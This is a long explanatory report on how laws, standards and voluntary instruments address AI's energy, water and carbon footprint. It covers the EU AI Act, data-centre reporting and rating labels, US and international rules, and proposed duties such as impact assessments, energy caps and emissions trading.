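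A provider needs more evidence to publish a claim that its service is frugal under the specification. It has to give a quantified life-cycle assessment, details of the practices it followed and a list of possible indirect harms. If it also claims that the service does more environmental good than harm, it can't count carbon offsets or purchases of low-carbon electricity. AlgorithmWatch, however, includes offsetting among the measures it recommends, as do Corrêa and Mönig. A team could therefore use offsets to satisfy part of one instrument but not to support this claim under the specification.

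Tools for showing compliance with the AI Act focus on records. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act into 66 checks for high-risk systems. Only one directly concerns the environment. It verifies that the system tracks its energy consumption and carbon footprint, so the large mail-sorting model would pass as easily as the small one. Buscemi and colleagues also applied their checks to software that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by the Swedish company Scania. Their table of results covers subjects such as human oversight, robustness, privacy and fairness, but has no entry for the energy check.

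| Instrument | What the team has to produce | Numerical limit | What stays vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch's checklists | Resource budget, efficiency metrics, emissions records | None | How strict the budget should be |
| AFNOR's specification | Proof that the task needs AI, life-cycle comparison, documented decisions | Optional CO2 budget, set by the team | When a service is frugal enough |
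| Energy labels | Little, since the label supplies the rating | None | Accuracy on the team's own task |
| Corrêa and Mönig's catalogue | Tracked emissions, efficiency measures, offsetting policy | Fixed limits by class | Which of two permitted designs to prefer |
| HEAT, by Hollanek and colleagues | Reasons for using AI, carbon and life-cycle estimates | None | What result should stop a project |
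| Checks by Buscemi and colleagues | Evidence that the system tracks energy and carbon | None | Whether the consumption is acceptable |

### Use by real teams

The French bank Crédit Agricole (2026) describes in unusual detail such a process in its data and AI unit, the DataLab Groupe. From the start of a project, carbon impact counts as much as performance or cost. Teams begin with simple models and move to complex ones only when results show a need. They measure the impact of their own code with CodeCarbon and of language models with EcoLogits. Creedengo, an automatic code checker, flags inefficient patterns during code review. The group also has seven "Design Authorities" to help spread these practices.

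This covers most parts of a checkable requirement, but Crédit Agricole doesn't publish a limit or explain how a team should decide when carbon and performance conflict. Giving them equal status doesn't settle whether 4,900 kWh outweighs 200,000 errors. The bank also reports no energy savings and describes no project in which carbon changed the choice of model.

The bank reports 91% alignment with the practices in the AFNOR specification, which it helped to write. The specification has 31 practices, and no whole number of them rounds to 91%, so the bank must have used partial scores, weights or a shorter list. It doesn't explain the calculation, so other organisations can't compare their scores with this one.

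AFNOR also intended the specification as a basis for public buyers to set environmental criteria in their contracts. Ecolab's *Engagement Kit for Frugal AI* adds a list of practices that public and private organisations can adapt and cite in their AI charters. A charter is easier to adopt than a purchasing rule, because no supplier loses a contract over it. On its web page *Digital ecological footprint*, Ecolab invites people who have used the specification to email their experience. The page links to nine press articles about the launch but gives no example of a public purchase.

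## What do laws and official standards now require?

Companies can choose whether to follow the AFNOR specification. Laws leave them less choice, but few cover the decision that sustainability by design is about. In the mail-sorting example, EU law would let the company use the model that takes 50 times the electricity without recording why. As of December 2026, the rules restrict how people may build something, require them to document its resource use for an authority, require them to publish that use, or invite voluntary action.

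| What it demands | Measure | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design limits | German Energy Efficiency Act | Data centres | Enacted 2023, with limits that tighten in stages |
| Design limits | EU ecodesign rules for servers | Server makers | In force since 2020, with wide exemptions |
| Documents | AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Developers of general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
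| Documents | AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Publication | EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centres of 500 kW and above | In force |
| Publication | EU rating scheme for data centres | The same sites | Adopted by the Commission in September 2026, result of scrutiny unclear |
| Publication | EU corporate sustainability reporting | Very large companies | In force, narrowed in 2026 |
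| Voluntary action | AI Act, Article 95; EU code of practice; OECD and UNESCO principles | Whoever chooses to take part | In effect |
| Design limits | EU minimum standards for data centres | New and existing sites | Proposal planned for 2027 |

### Limits on buildings and machines

Germany has the clearest design duty. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024) describes how the country's 2023 act requires a data centre to reach a PUE between 1.5 and 1.2 and to reuse 10% to 20% of its energy, depending on its age. The strictest PUE limit, 1.2, applies to sites that open from July 2026, so their architects have to plan for it. Half of a site's electricity must come from renewable sources, rising to all of it from 1 January 2027. Operators can meet that target by buying certificates, without changing the building. Operators must also tell customers each year how much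 energy those customers used, which companies renting servers usually don't know.

Other countries have looser limits, or limits that cover fewer data centres. China lowered its required PUE from 1.5 in 2013 to 1.3 in 2021, yet most of its data centres still ran at 1.4 to 2.0 in the latest figures that Ebert and colleagues cite. Japan's Energy Conservation Act requires operators to take measures towards 1.4 by 2030, and Singapore's 2024 roadmap aims for 1.3 or less within ten years. Australia's government buys data-centre services only from sites with a five-star energy rating and a PUE of 1.4 or lower. California requires any of the state's own data centres with a PUE above 1.5 to cut it by at least 10% a year until it reaches 1.5, which would take a site at 2.0 up to three years.

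A 2019 EU regulation sets a minimum efficiency for servers' power supplies and a maximum for the power servers draw while idle. Idle power matters a great deal for AI, as the BLOOM service test showed. But the idle limit exempts high-performance computing servers and servers with built-in accelerators, which include much of the hardware that AI runs on.

Many data centres also need an environmental assessment before construction, which can lead to design changes while these are still inexpensive. Le Goff (2025) argues in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* that these assessments examine one site at a time, so they miss the combined effect of many new sites, and that they do not address existing facilities.

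None of these rules applies to a model. The same rules apply whether the large or the small mail-sorting model is used, if both run in the same German data centre.

### The AI Act: documents for the authorities

Article 1 of the EU's AI Act lists environmental protection among the Act's aims, but no article limits energy use. The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, barely mentioned the environment. In June 2023 the European Parliament asked for environmental principles, energy reporting and a sustainability assessment for the large models then called foundation models. Negotiators on the final text kept a reduced form of the energy reporting but dropped the principles and the explicit assessment.

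The first reporting duty in the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 11 requires the provider (the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name) to keep technical documentation. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including the computing resources used to develop, train, test and validate the system. The list does not include energy use, so an official who wanted that figure would have to estimate it from the type of chip and the hours of use.

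This duty does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The official reason is that standards and national authorities were not ready. Smaller firms may use a simplified form. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

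Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep the documentation listed in Annex XI, which includes the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A developer who did not meter the training run may estimate the figure from the computing resources used. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendments neither suspended nor deferred the documentation duty.

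There are two large gaps in who has to report. First, developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption is based on the assumption that open developers already publish the important details, but Ebert and colleagues point out that those details need not include energy. The second gap is fine-tuning. Ebert and colleagues worried that even a small adjustment to somebody else's model would make a company a provider with its own duties, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of about a third of the computation used to train the original model. Bloomz-7B, an open model, took 51,686 kWh to train and 7,571 kWh, or 15% as much, to fine-tune. If computation is proportional to energy, a company that did only the fine-tuning would fall below the threshold and have nothing to report.

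#### Who sees the figure

The energy figure goes to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, and to national authorities, but only on request. Companies that build products on the model receive the documents listed in Annex XII, which does not mention energy. Confidentiality rules keep the figure from everyone else.

The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and lawmakers could have made them publish energy use in a similar way but did not. The company with the mail-sorting problem would still have to rely on outside estimates to compare the energy use of two providers' models.

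#### Why leaving out inference matters

Ebert and colleagues conclude that Annex XI covers only the energy used to develop a model. If a developer uses 50 gigawatt-hours to train a model that then answers a billion requests a day at 0.3 Wh each, answering requests uses 300 megawatt-hours a day and exceeds the training energy after about five and a half months. Under their reading, the required documentation would not include this energy.

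The omission can also make a good design look bad. A developer might spend extra energy distilling a large model into a small one so that each answer uses less. The documentation would include the energy used for the extra training but not the energy saved when the model is used.

Ebert and colleagues argue that the Act, properly interpreted, already closes part of this gap. Developers must give downstream companies the technical information they need to use a model, and a company can't buy the right amount of computing capacity without knowing how much each answer uses. Under this interpretation, developers would have to provide at most a figure per answer. The total also depends on the number of requests, which nobody has to disclose.

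Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, also fill in a form with the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, the method used to calculate it, and the number of arithmetic operations the model needs for a sample inference task. The operation count is a poor guide to energy use, because batching lowers the energy per token while the arithmetic stays about the same. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, which does not contain the form.

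#### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand this documentation, evaluate models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can break the law by omitting the energy figure or giving a false one, but the law doesn't limit how high the figure can be.

The July amendments added powers to carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The regulation grants these powers over certain AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own model and those inside very large online platforms. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent guide to the changes, instead describes them as powers over the providers of general-purpose models. The new powers don't add to the duty to document energy use.

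#### Could the risk rules amount to a design duty?

One part of the Act might require more than documentation. Providers of high-risk systems, and of general-purpose models with systemic risk, must assess and mitigate risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Ebert and colleagues argue that this covers environmental harm. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights treats environmental protection, democracy and the rule of law only as guiding principles, but Article 1 of the AI Act lists all three alongside fundamental rights. Ebert and colleagues infer that lawmakers meant the Act's references to fundamental rights to cover all three, because otherwise the promised "high level of protection" for the environment would have almost no content.

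The legislative history counts against this reading. Parliament asked for an explicit sustainability assessment and did not get it, and a court could treat the omission as deliberate. Ebert and colleagues reply that the omission should not settle the matter, given the aims in Article 1. The code of practice gives their view little support. It lists four risks that every signatory must assess, and environmental damage is not among them: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Even if a court accepted the reading, a developer could comply by assessing its footprint and making a modest change, because the Act sets no level at which an environmental risk becomes unacceptable.

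#### Standards, voluntary codes and the review

Article 95 of the Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct for companies. One suggested subject is reducing AI's environmental impact through energy-efficient programming and efficient design, training and use. In that article, the 2026 amendments changed only a paragraph about smaller firms.

Article 40 of the AI Act requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies for documents on reducing the resource use of high-risk systems and on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirement it covers. But the Act has no efficiency requirement, so for a standard on efficient development this presumption would cover little beyond documentation. The amendments added another request under Article 40, for standards that help companies comply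 with the AI Act and product safety law together, and left the passage on energy unchanged.

Under Article 112, the Commission must report by August 2028 on progress on energy standards for general-purpose models and on whether binding measures are needed. By then the duty to document energy use will have applied for three years.

### Data centres in the EU: from reports to labels

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 covers data centres, where most AI runs. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment must report every year to an EU database. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out what they must report, including energy and water use, waste heat and renewable electricity. From these reports the Commission calculates power usage effectiveness (PUE), water use per unit of computing energy, the share of energy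 reused and the share from renewable sources. It publishes the results only in aggregate, so a customer can't look up a particular site. The first reports were due by 15 September 2024 and the next by 15 May 2025, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*.

The data are still poor. Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres* reports that only about a third of operators had submitted complete data. Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* reviews the first public analysis, from July 2025, and says the data are probably the most complete in the public domain but have significant gaps. Ebert and colleagues offer one possible reason, a 2023 industry survey in which 56% of European respondents expected to need a year or more before they could collect adequate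 power data. However, the question may have concerned individual servers, while the law accepts readings taken further upstream.

#### The proposed rating scheme

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published the text of its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The Commission can adopt such a regulation itself, but it takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports a two-month scrutiny period, which would have ended in late November. The outcome was still unclear at the start of December, so the scheme is best treated as proposed.

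Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July 2026 draft of the EU delegated act. Each site of 500 kW or more would get a public label, valid for one year, with a grade from A to G for PUE and another for water. The first labels would appear by 15 August 2027. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), from an earlier draft in March, contain the PUE classes, which the July draft kept. The various national limits can be placed on one scale using these classes.

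| Class in the drafts | PUE | Where some limits and averages would fall |
|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 1.15 | |
| B | Above 1.15, up to 1.25 | German limit for new sites (1.2) |
| C | Above 1.25, up to 1.35 | China's requirement and Singapore's target (1.3) |
| D | Above 1.35, up to 1.5 | Japan's target and Australia's purchasing rule (1.4); California's limit for state sites (1.5) |
| E | Above 1.5, up to 1.7 | EU average in 2023 (1.6) |
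| F | Above 1.7, up to 1.9 | |
| G | Above 1.9 | |

The water grades run from A, at no more than 0.10 litres per kWh of computing energy, to G, at more than 1 litre. The July draft counts all freshwater, while the March draft counted only drinking water. A site that cools its servers with river water or groundwater would have to include that water, which matters in places like Aragón. The grade still does not reflect whether the river is short of water.

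The label would also show where the electricity comes from. A site could count certificates from any connected electricity market without matching the hours of generation to the hours of use, so it could report solar power for computing done at night. A separate, stricter indicator would require new generating capacity and matched hours.

The July draft also moves the point where computing energy is measured to the rack. This should worsen PUE values, if anything, because electricity lost on the way to the rack would no longer count as computing energy, while the building's total would stay the same. Linklaters, however, expects the change to improve PUE values.

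The draft's one direct link to design is that operators may request a label for a data centre that is still being planned or built, if they report the required indicators. Requesting the label is voluntary, and a G rating would not stop them from building the data centre.

#### Objections to the label

Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the March draft for not addressing the efficiency of computing equipment. For example, a hypothetical site that uses 10 megawatts for computing and 2.5 for everything else has a PUE of 1.25 and is graded B. If the operator switches off idle servers, computing might fall to 8 megawatts but everything else only to 2.3, because some of the overhead is fixed. The site then uses 2.2 megawatts less, but its PUE rises to about 1.29 and its grade falls to C. The Commission has to review the scheme by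 the end of 2028 and may consider indicators for computing equipment and audits of the reported data.

Peters (2026) objects to the rating scheme on behalf of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body, in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*. Geography does affect power usage effectiveness (PUE), since a site in southern Spain usually needs more cooling than one in Sweden. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) presents the label as a way to compare sites within the same region, which partly answers the objection. But the drafts use the same classes everywhere, and a bank or public buyer that asks for an A is unlikely to adjust for climate. Linklaters expects the label to influence access to finance and public contracts, so the grade could affect data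 centre design even without a legal minimum.

#### The planned minimum standards

*EU plans energy standards for data centres* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission announced minimum performance standards for new and existing data centres, which may become law. A public consultation runs until 14 December, and the Commission plans a legislative proposal for the second quarter of 2027. The supporting study started in early 2026 and is due to run for 24 months, so the proposal is due before the study ends.

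### Reports on whole companies

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires large companies to publish information including their emissions and energy use. In 2026, lawmakers narrowed it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. A related directive on due diligence requires companies to look for environmental harm in their supply chains. It now covers only companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover, which have until 2029 to comply. The 2026 changes also removed the due diligence directive's requirement to adopt a climate transition plan, which came closer than the reporting rules to requiring companies to change what they do.

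The largest AI companies are big enough to still be covered by the reporting directive, but most start-ups are not. Le Goff criticises the directive because it sets no sanctions of its own. The reported figures also cover a whole company. Google's emissions, for example, come from search, video and cloud services as well as Gemini, so even a complete report would not give an AI developer's customers the footprint of a model.

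### The United States

Ebert and colleagues found no US federal efficiency requirement for data centres. In January 2025 President Biden ordered that AI data centres on federal land should come with new clean power. President Trump revoked that order six months later in an order meant to speed up permits. Senator Edward Markey's AI Environmental Impacts Act, introduced in February 2024, would have required studies and set up voluntary reporting, but it expired without a vote when that Congress ended. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted climate disclosure rules for listed companies in 2024, then stopped defending them in court, and they have never taken effect.

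States have gone further. California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act applies to public and private companies that do business in the state and have over $1 billion in annual revenue. Starting in 2026, they must report their own emissions, and starting in 2027, those of their suppliers and customers. Like the EU directive, the act covers a company's total emissions and does not require a separate figure for AI. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites drawing 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their consumption in a grid emergency. This law directly regulates design, although its purpose is to prevent blackouts.

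### International principles

Two intergovernmental texts mention the subject, but neither is legally binding. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024 to add an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in 2021, is much more specific. It calls on governments and companies to assess the carbon footprint, energy use and raw materials of AI systems over their whole life cycle, and on developers to favour methods that use less data, energy and other resources. It also advises against using AI where the environmental harm would be disproportionate. The Recommendation therefore covers both efficiency and sufficiency, and goes further on AI models than any binding law described here.

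The UN Secretary-General began an initiative on disclosure in June 2026. His office can't make law, so companies can choose not to take part. The Coalition for Sustainable AI, launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is also voluntary.

### Paperwork or preparation?

Le Goff criticizes the European rules because most are voluntary or weakly enforced, and because they leave the underlying market failure in place, in which developers do not pay for the environmental damage they cause. A company can document a wasteful model, publish a poor PUE and sign no code, and still comply with nearly all the rules. Ebert and colleagues value the reporting but call the lack of binding efficiency and renewable energy targets at EU level a major limitation.

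The usual argument for requiring reporting before setting limits is that regulators need comparable data to set sensible ones. The European Commission follows this order with data centres, since its study for the minimum standards builds on the first two rounds of reporting. Le Goff partly agrees, and he also recommends more transparency from AI providers. A badly chosen limit can also do harm. If the EU had set a strict PUE ceiling without considering water use, operators in dry regions would have had a reason to switch to evaporative cooling.

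For data centres, however, the case for waiting to set limits is weaker than it seems. PUE has had an agreed method of measurement for years, and Germany set limits in 2023 without waiting for the EU's database. The Irish Times reports that EU capacity should grow from 12 gigawatts in 2025 to 28 in 2030, so more than half of the capacity in 2030 would be new. A law proposed in mid-2027 would come after architects had finished many of the designs.

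The case for collecting data first is stronger for AI models, because published figures such as Google's and Mistral AI's are hard to compare. The AI Office will be able to compare the energy figures it collects through the AI Act's documentation only if developers calculate them in the same way, and Article 53 allows the Commission to prescribe a common method. Even with one, companies choosing between models will not see the figures.

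## What stronger legal duties have been proposed, and what speaks against them?

Developers of large models must document how much energy training takes, but no EU law requires them to use less. Hacker proposed several duties that would, and he has since co-written two more sets of proposals. One is in the paper by Ebert and colleagues. The other, *Towards a Sustainable and Competitive AI Economy* (Gupta, Hacker and colleagues, 2026), makes some 30 recommendations to the German environment ministry. None of these proposals is before a legislature, though the European Parliament backed a weaker form of the impact assessment Hacker proposed in 2023.

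### An impact assessment for every AI system

Hacker proposes a law requiring every developer to compare the available designs and, where two perform about equally well, choose the one with the smaller climate footprint. Parliament's version covered only high-risk systems and the largest models. Ebert and colleagues also want developers to consider methods that use no AI.

The obvious objection is the cost to small developers. In the mail-sorting example, the small model uses 2,700 kWh a year, which is about 1.1 tonnes of CO2 on a grid at 400 grams per kWh. If an assessment takes one working day at €30 an hour and leads to changes that halve those emissions, each tonne avoided costs about €440. If the same day's work leads the company to use the small model instead of the large one, it avoids about 23 tonnes at roughly €10 each. Assessments are therefore good value for large systems but not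 for small ones.

Hacker responds that developers need to consider only designs they can reasonably afford, which limits the work but doesn't remove it. Exempting systems below a minimum size would help more. Ebert and colleagues suggest a threshold for a different duty, under which developers would report changes to somebody else's model only if those changes are energy-intensive. A threshold here would give up the idea that every system counts, and it would still treat a wasteful film recommender and a wasteful medical system alike.

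Uncertain estimates are a problem mainly when designs have similar environmental impacts. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of two can't show which of two models is better if they differ by 30%, so a law that penalized the wrong choice would punish bad luck. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the duty only when designs differ by more than a stated factor, such as three.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because a developer who wants the large model can always define "similar performance" narrowly. Hacker proposes that industry codes of conduct set the thresholds for each sector. Under the GDPR, the Commission can make a code generally valid across the EU, and he wants the same for AI, so that companies following an approved code know they are complying. The thresholds would then be public and the same for competitors. But industry would do much of the drafting, and Hacker lists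 regulatory capture and weak representation of consumers among the drawbacks of such codes. Le Goff warns that companies can capture standards bodies too.

### An assessment before anyone builds the data centre

Şimşek proposes a separate assessment for infrastructure before construction starts. It would cover access to low-carbon power and cooling water, the distance to homes, effects on public health, and emissions from construction and hardware. The main addition is air pollution from power stations and backup generators, which harms people nearby and isn't included in carbon figures. Şimşek would also include data centres in orbit, which barely exist yet, because rocket launches pollute the upper atmosphere and debris endangers other satellites.

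Many data centres already need an environmental assessment, so a developer can fairly ask what another one would add apart from delay. Şimşek's version would cover more harms, but Le Goff's criticism that assessors look at one site at a time still applies, since ten data centres on the same river could each pass. To prevent this, an authority would have to limit the total water use from the river and subtract each new permit from that limit. EU water law doesn't set such a limit, but Hacker argues that, after a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, authorities must at least consider a data centre's water consumption before they approve it.

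### Limits on the power for training

Hacker also suggests that developers should train models only at sites that get a minimum share of their electricity from renewable sources, for example 50%. Germany already requires that share, but only of data centres in Germany, whereas Hacker's rule would bind the developer.

If companies respond to strict rules by moving abroad, a rule about buildings no longer applies to them, but a rule about developers can apply wherever they train. The AI Act already covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, and Ebert and colleagues rely on this to answer concerns about Europe's competitiveness. Under a rule about developers, a company that trained in Texas would still have to show where its power came from. But European officials would struggle to check a power contract in Texas, and the company could keep its model out of Europe.

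Inside the EU, a 50% minimum for renewable energy might change very little. Gupta and colleagues cite a Commission report that puts the renewable share of EU data centres' energy at 86%, so the average site would already comply. But this depends on what counts as renewable. Şimşek points to studies in which technology companies overstated their emissions cuts by buying renewable energy certificates.

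Even a direct contract with a wind farm may add no renewable electricity. If a developer buys 25 gigawatt-hours from an existing wind farm, the farm's earlier customers have to get that electricity elsewhere, perhaps from gas. Ebert and colleagues, and later Gupta and colleagues, therefore want AI companies and data centres to get new renewable capacity built to match their extra demand. This rule is better than a minimum share but harder to enforce, because somebody has to judge whether an investor would have built the capacity anyway. Both groups leave open which consumption would count.

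Moving training to sunny regions would also often raise water use, as in Aragón. Hacker thinks federated learning, in which many separate machines train a shared model without pooling their data, might save both water and energy. This would need more research to become a solution, since today's largest models train on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. He concedes that each region will probably have to find its own balance.

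Ebert and colleagues also propose restricting training and some uses, such as recreational ones, to hours when electricity demand is low. This would relieve the grid but, like carbon-aware scheduling, would leave chips idle for part of the day, and operators might buy more of them.

### Audited figures and a right to an efficient model

Gupta and colleagues want developers to publish energy figures that cover inference as well as training, and independent auditors to check them. Companies object that energy use reveals a model's size, which they treat as a trade secret. Gupta and colleagues answer that the public need for the data outweighs this disadvantage. As a compromise, Ebert and colleagues propose that companies publish only aggregate figures, but these would do little to help a customer choose between two models.

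Gupta and colleagues also propose two rights for users. The first would let people switch off AI features in products such as search engines and have the setting last. The second would let chatbot users choose to have the provider's most energy-efficient suitable model answer by default. Extended reasoning would be off unless the user turned it on, with a warning about the extra energy. The AI Energy Score project found that reasoning models use 30 times as much energy as other models on average, and 150 to 700 times as much in particular cases.

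The Digital Services Act, a European precedent, obliges very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, but according to Gupta and colleagues, platforms have made that option cumbersome and let it lapse. The proposed right could also increase energy use, because many providers automatically send easy questions to small models, while users who choose for themselves may pick the largest one every time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this, and would drop the rule on reasoning if studies showed that automatic routing saves significantly more energy.

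### Energy budgets by social usefulness

Hacker's most ambitious idea is to set energy or emissions caps for AI systems according to how useful they are to society. Regulators would sort uses into high, medium and low benefit. Medicine, public administration and transport would mostly count as high, and entertainment, marketing and advertising mostly as low. A system for diagnosing disease could use more energy than one for generating jokes, and its developer would have more leeway in the impact assessment.

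Someone would have to rank AI uses by their benefit, and Hacker's starting point shows how difficult that is. He would put most of the uses in the AI Act's annexes of high-risk systems into the high-benefit class. These include software that screens job applicants, which is listed because it can harm people. That is a weak reason to give it a generous energy budget. Oil exploration isn't obviously in any of his categories and would presumably land in the middle. Şimşek is sympathetic to the scheme and suggests treating projects that verifiably reduce environmental harm as model high-benefit uses, with more generous caps than entertainment or advertising. That would help climate projects, but it doesn't settle how to classify oil exploration or recruitment software.

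Hacker replies that a society with limited room for emissions has to have this argument. That is true of emissions as a whole, but it doesn't follow that officials should settle the argument for each kind of software. Governments don't normally ration electricity according to whether a household is watching a film or studying.

General-purpose models create a second difficulty, because one training run serves many uses. Hacker suggests attributing a fixed fraction of the model's footprint, such as a thousandth, to each use. If training emitted 10,000 tonnes, each use would count for 10 tonnes. Regulators would then count only a tenth of the training emissions if 100 applications ran on the model, and 50 times the actual amount if 50,000 did. His alternative is to count only fine-tuning and operation, with lower caps to compensate. That avoids the arbitrary fraction but leaves the original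 training uncapped.

Two different caps would be even harder to apply to a chatbot, because the same person may ask about a rash and then ask for a limerick. Providers would have to classify what people write to know which cap applies, so an environmental rule would give them a reason to monitor conversations.

Caps may also favour those who already have the most. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) warns that restrictions can entrench inequality and let private companies monopolise AI. It proposes a right of access to AI that also obliges governments to keep energy demand sustainable, but it does not resolve the conflict between these two aims. In an article on the Warwick Business School website, Frederik Dahlmann and Shweta Singh suggest a milder option, in which employers set budgets for AI use much as they limit business travel. They also suggest compute budgets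 for non-essential and entertainment uses.

Hacker also sees a way to weigh usefulness without new legislation. Under the GDPR, a company that processes personal data needs a legitimate purpose, and he would treat processing as illegitimate when its environmental harm is clearly excessive compared with its benefit to society. The same reasoning can work against individuals, because a court might weigh a person's right to erasure against the electricity needed to retrain a model without their data.

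#### Reserved capacity for public-interest work

Şimşek's alternative leaves commercial uses alone but would oblige large data centre operators and cloud providers to reserve a share of their GPU time for projects in fields such as climate modelling and public health. Independent certifiers would decide which projects qualify.

Reserving capacity this way avoids ranking every use, since certifiers judge only the projects that apply. But it may not save any energy. An operator with 10,000 GPUs that has to reserve 500 of them may buy 500 more, and reserved chips draw power even when no certified project is using them. Şimşek recognises this and wants the obligation to come with binding limits on energy and emissions. The environmental benefit would come from those limits.

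Şimşek expects strong resistance to any scheme that ranks uses of AI, because companies earn money from uses of low social value. His example is OpenAI's 2025 announcement that it would let verified adults generate erotic content. Competition between countries also makes such a scheme harder, because each has a reason to weaken its rules if others do.

### Emissions trading

Hacker would extend the EU Emissions Trading System to AI, and perhaps to all digital technology. The system caps total emissions from power stations, heavy industry, aviation and shipping. Companies must hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit, and they can buy and sell allowances. Hacker argues that digital technology causes up to 3.9% of global emissions, compared with about 2.5% for aviation, which the system already covers.

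The comparison with aviation is misleading. An airline burns its own fuel, so regulators have to charge the airline. A data centre usually buys electricity, and the power station has already paid for the emissions. If the data centre also had to hand in allowances, two companies would pay for the same tonne of emissions.

The cap also means that saving electricity does less to reduce emissions. Suppose a data centre uses less power, so the local power station emits 10 tonnes less. The station can sell its 10 spare allowances to a cement works, which then emits 10 tonnes more. In principle, total emissions under the cap stay the same unless regulators also withdraw allowances. This applies to every measure that reduces AI's electricity use within the EU, including the impact assessment.

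Bringing AI into the scheme could still make a difference in three areas. Some data centres generate their own power, and Gupta and colleagues want no exemptions for them. Most AI chips come from outside the EU. Much of the computing that Europeans use also takes place abroad, where power stations may pay little or nothing for their emissions.

Ebert and colleagues suggest a different market, in which the largest users would get a budget for the electricity they use for AI and could trade what they didn't need. Unlike the emissions cap, this would limit AI's electricity use directly, easing the strain on grids and leaving more renewable power for other industries. But a company running on new wind power would face the same limit as one running on coal, unless the budget took the source into account. Ebert and colleagues expect people to call the proposal far-reaching, and reply that emissions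 trading also met scepticism at first.

### Design rules or a carbon price?

If the aim is to cut greenhouse gases, there is a strong case against rules for AI alone. Under a single carbon price, every company cuts emissions wherever that costs less than paying the price. Suppose a cement works can avoid a tonne for €80 and an AI company for €300. Forcing the AI company to make the cut costs €220 more, enough to avoid almost three more tonnes at the cement works. Dahlmann and Singh write that research favours pricing carbon across the whole economy over targeting individual sectors.

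The mail-sorting example shows how expensive a design rule can become. The large model causes an extra 1,960 kg of emissions a month but saves about €99,000 in staff time, net of electricity costs. If a regulator decided that the two models performed "similarly" and made the company use the small one, each tonne avoided would cost about €50,000. A carbon price, at an assumed €70 per tonne allowance, would add about €137 to the large model's monthly cost, and the company would keep using that model.

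Rules can also delay systems that save energy. The heating model that saves a city a net 4 gigawatt-hours a year would lose 1 gigawatt-hour of savings if its assessment took three months.

Hacker's emphasis seems to have moved in this direction. Gupta and colleagues, including Hacker, call carbon pricing a "much more feasible option" than efficiency standards for developing models. Their recommendations include no consumption caps, and only government-supported pilot projects for impact assessments.

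#### Is the price high enough to matter?

Kunkel and colleagues object that the carbon price has been too low to change how anyone builds or uses AI, and a rough calculation supports them. A million median Gemini prompts use 240 kWh. On a grid that emits 400 grams of CO2 per kWh, an allowance price of €70 per tonne adds about €7 to their total cost. An economist would reply that a small bill means small damage, but this holds only if the price reflects the damage and the people choosing the model see the bill.

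Kunkel and colleagues also worry that companies will move their computing to avoid the price. These two objections are in tension, because a price too low to affect a company's choice of model is unlikely to make it move a data centre. Running an H100 chip at full power all year would cost about €170 in allowances, while the chip itself costs tens of thousands of euros.

The available research also suggests that relocation is a limited risk for now. In *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?*, a study for the German Environment Agency, Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues (2025) write that much computing could move abroad, either to existing data centres or to new ones built there instead of at home. They still judged the likely effect "moderate", because the industry is growing fast and can pass costs on to customers, and because data protection rules and companies' own climate goals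 keep some computing in place. They based this largely on economic theory and finished the work in December 2024. They warn that the risk would grow if countries with dirty electricity ended up with spare data centres.

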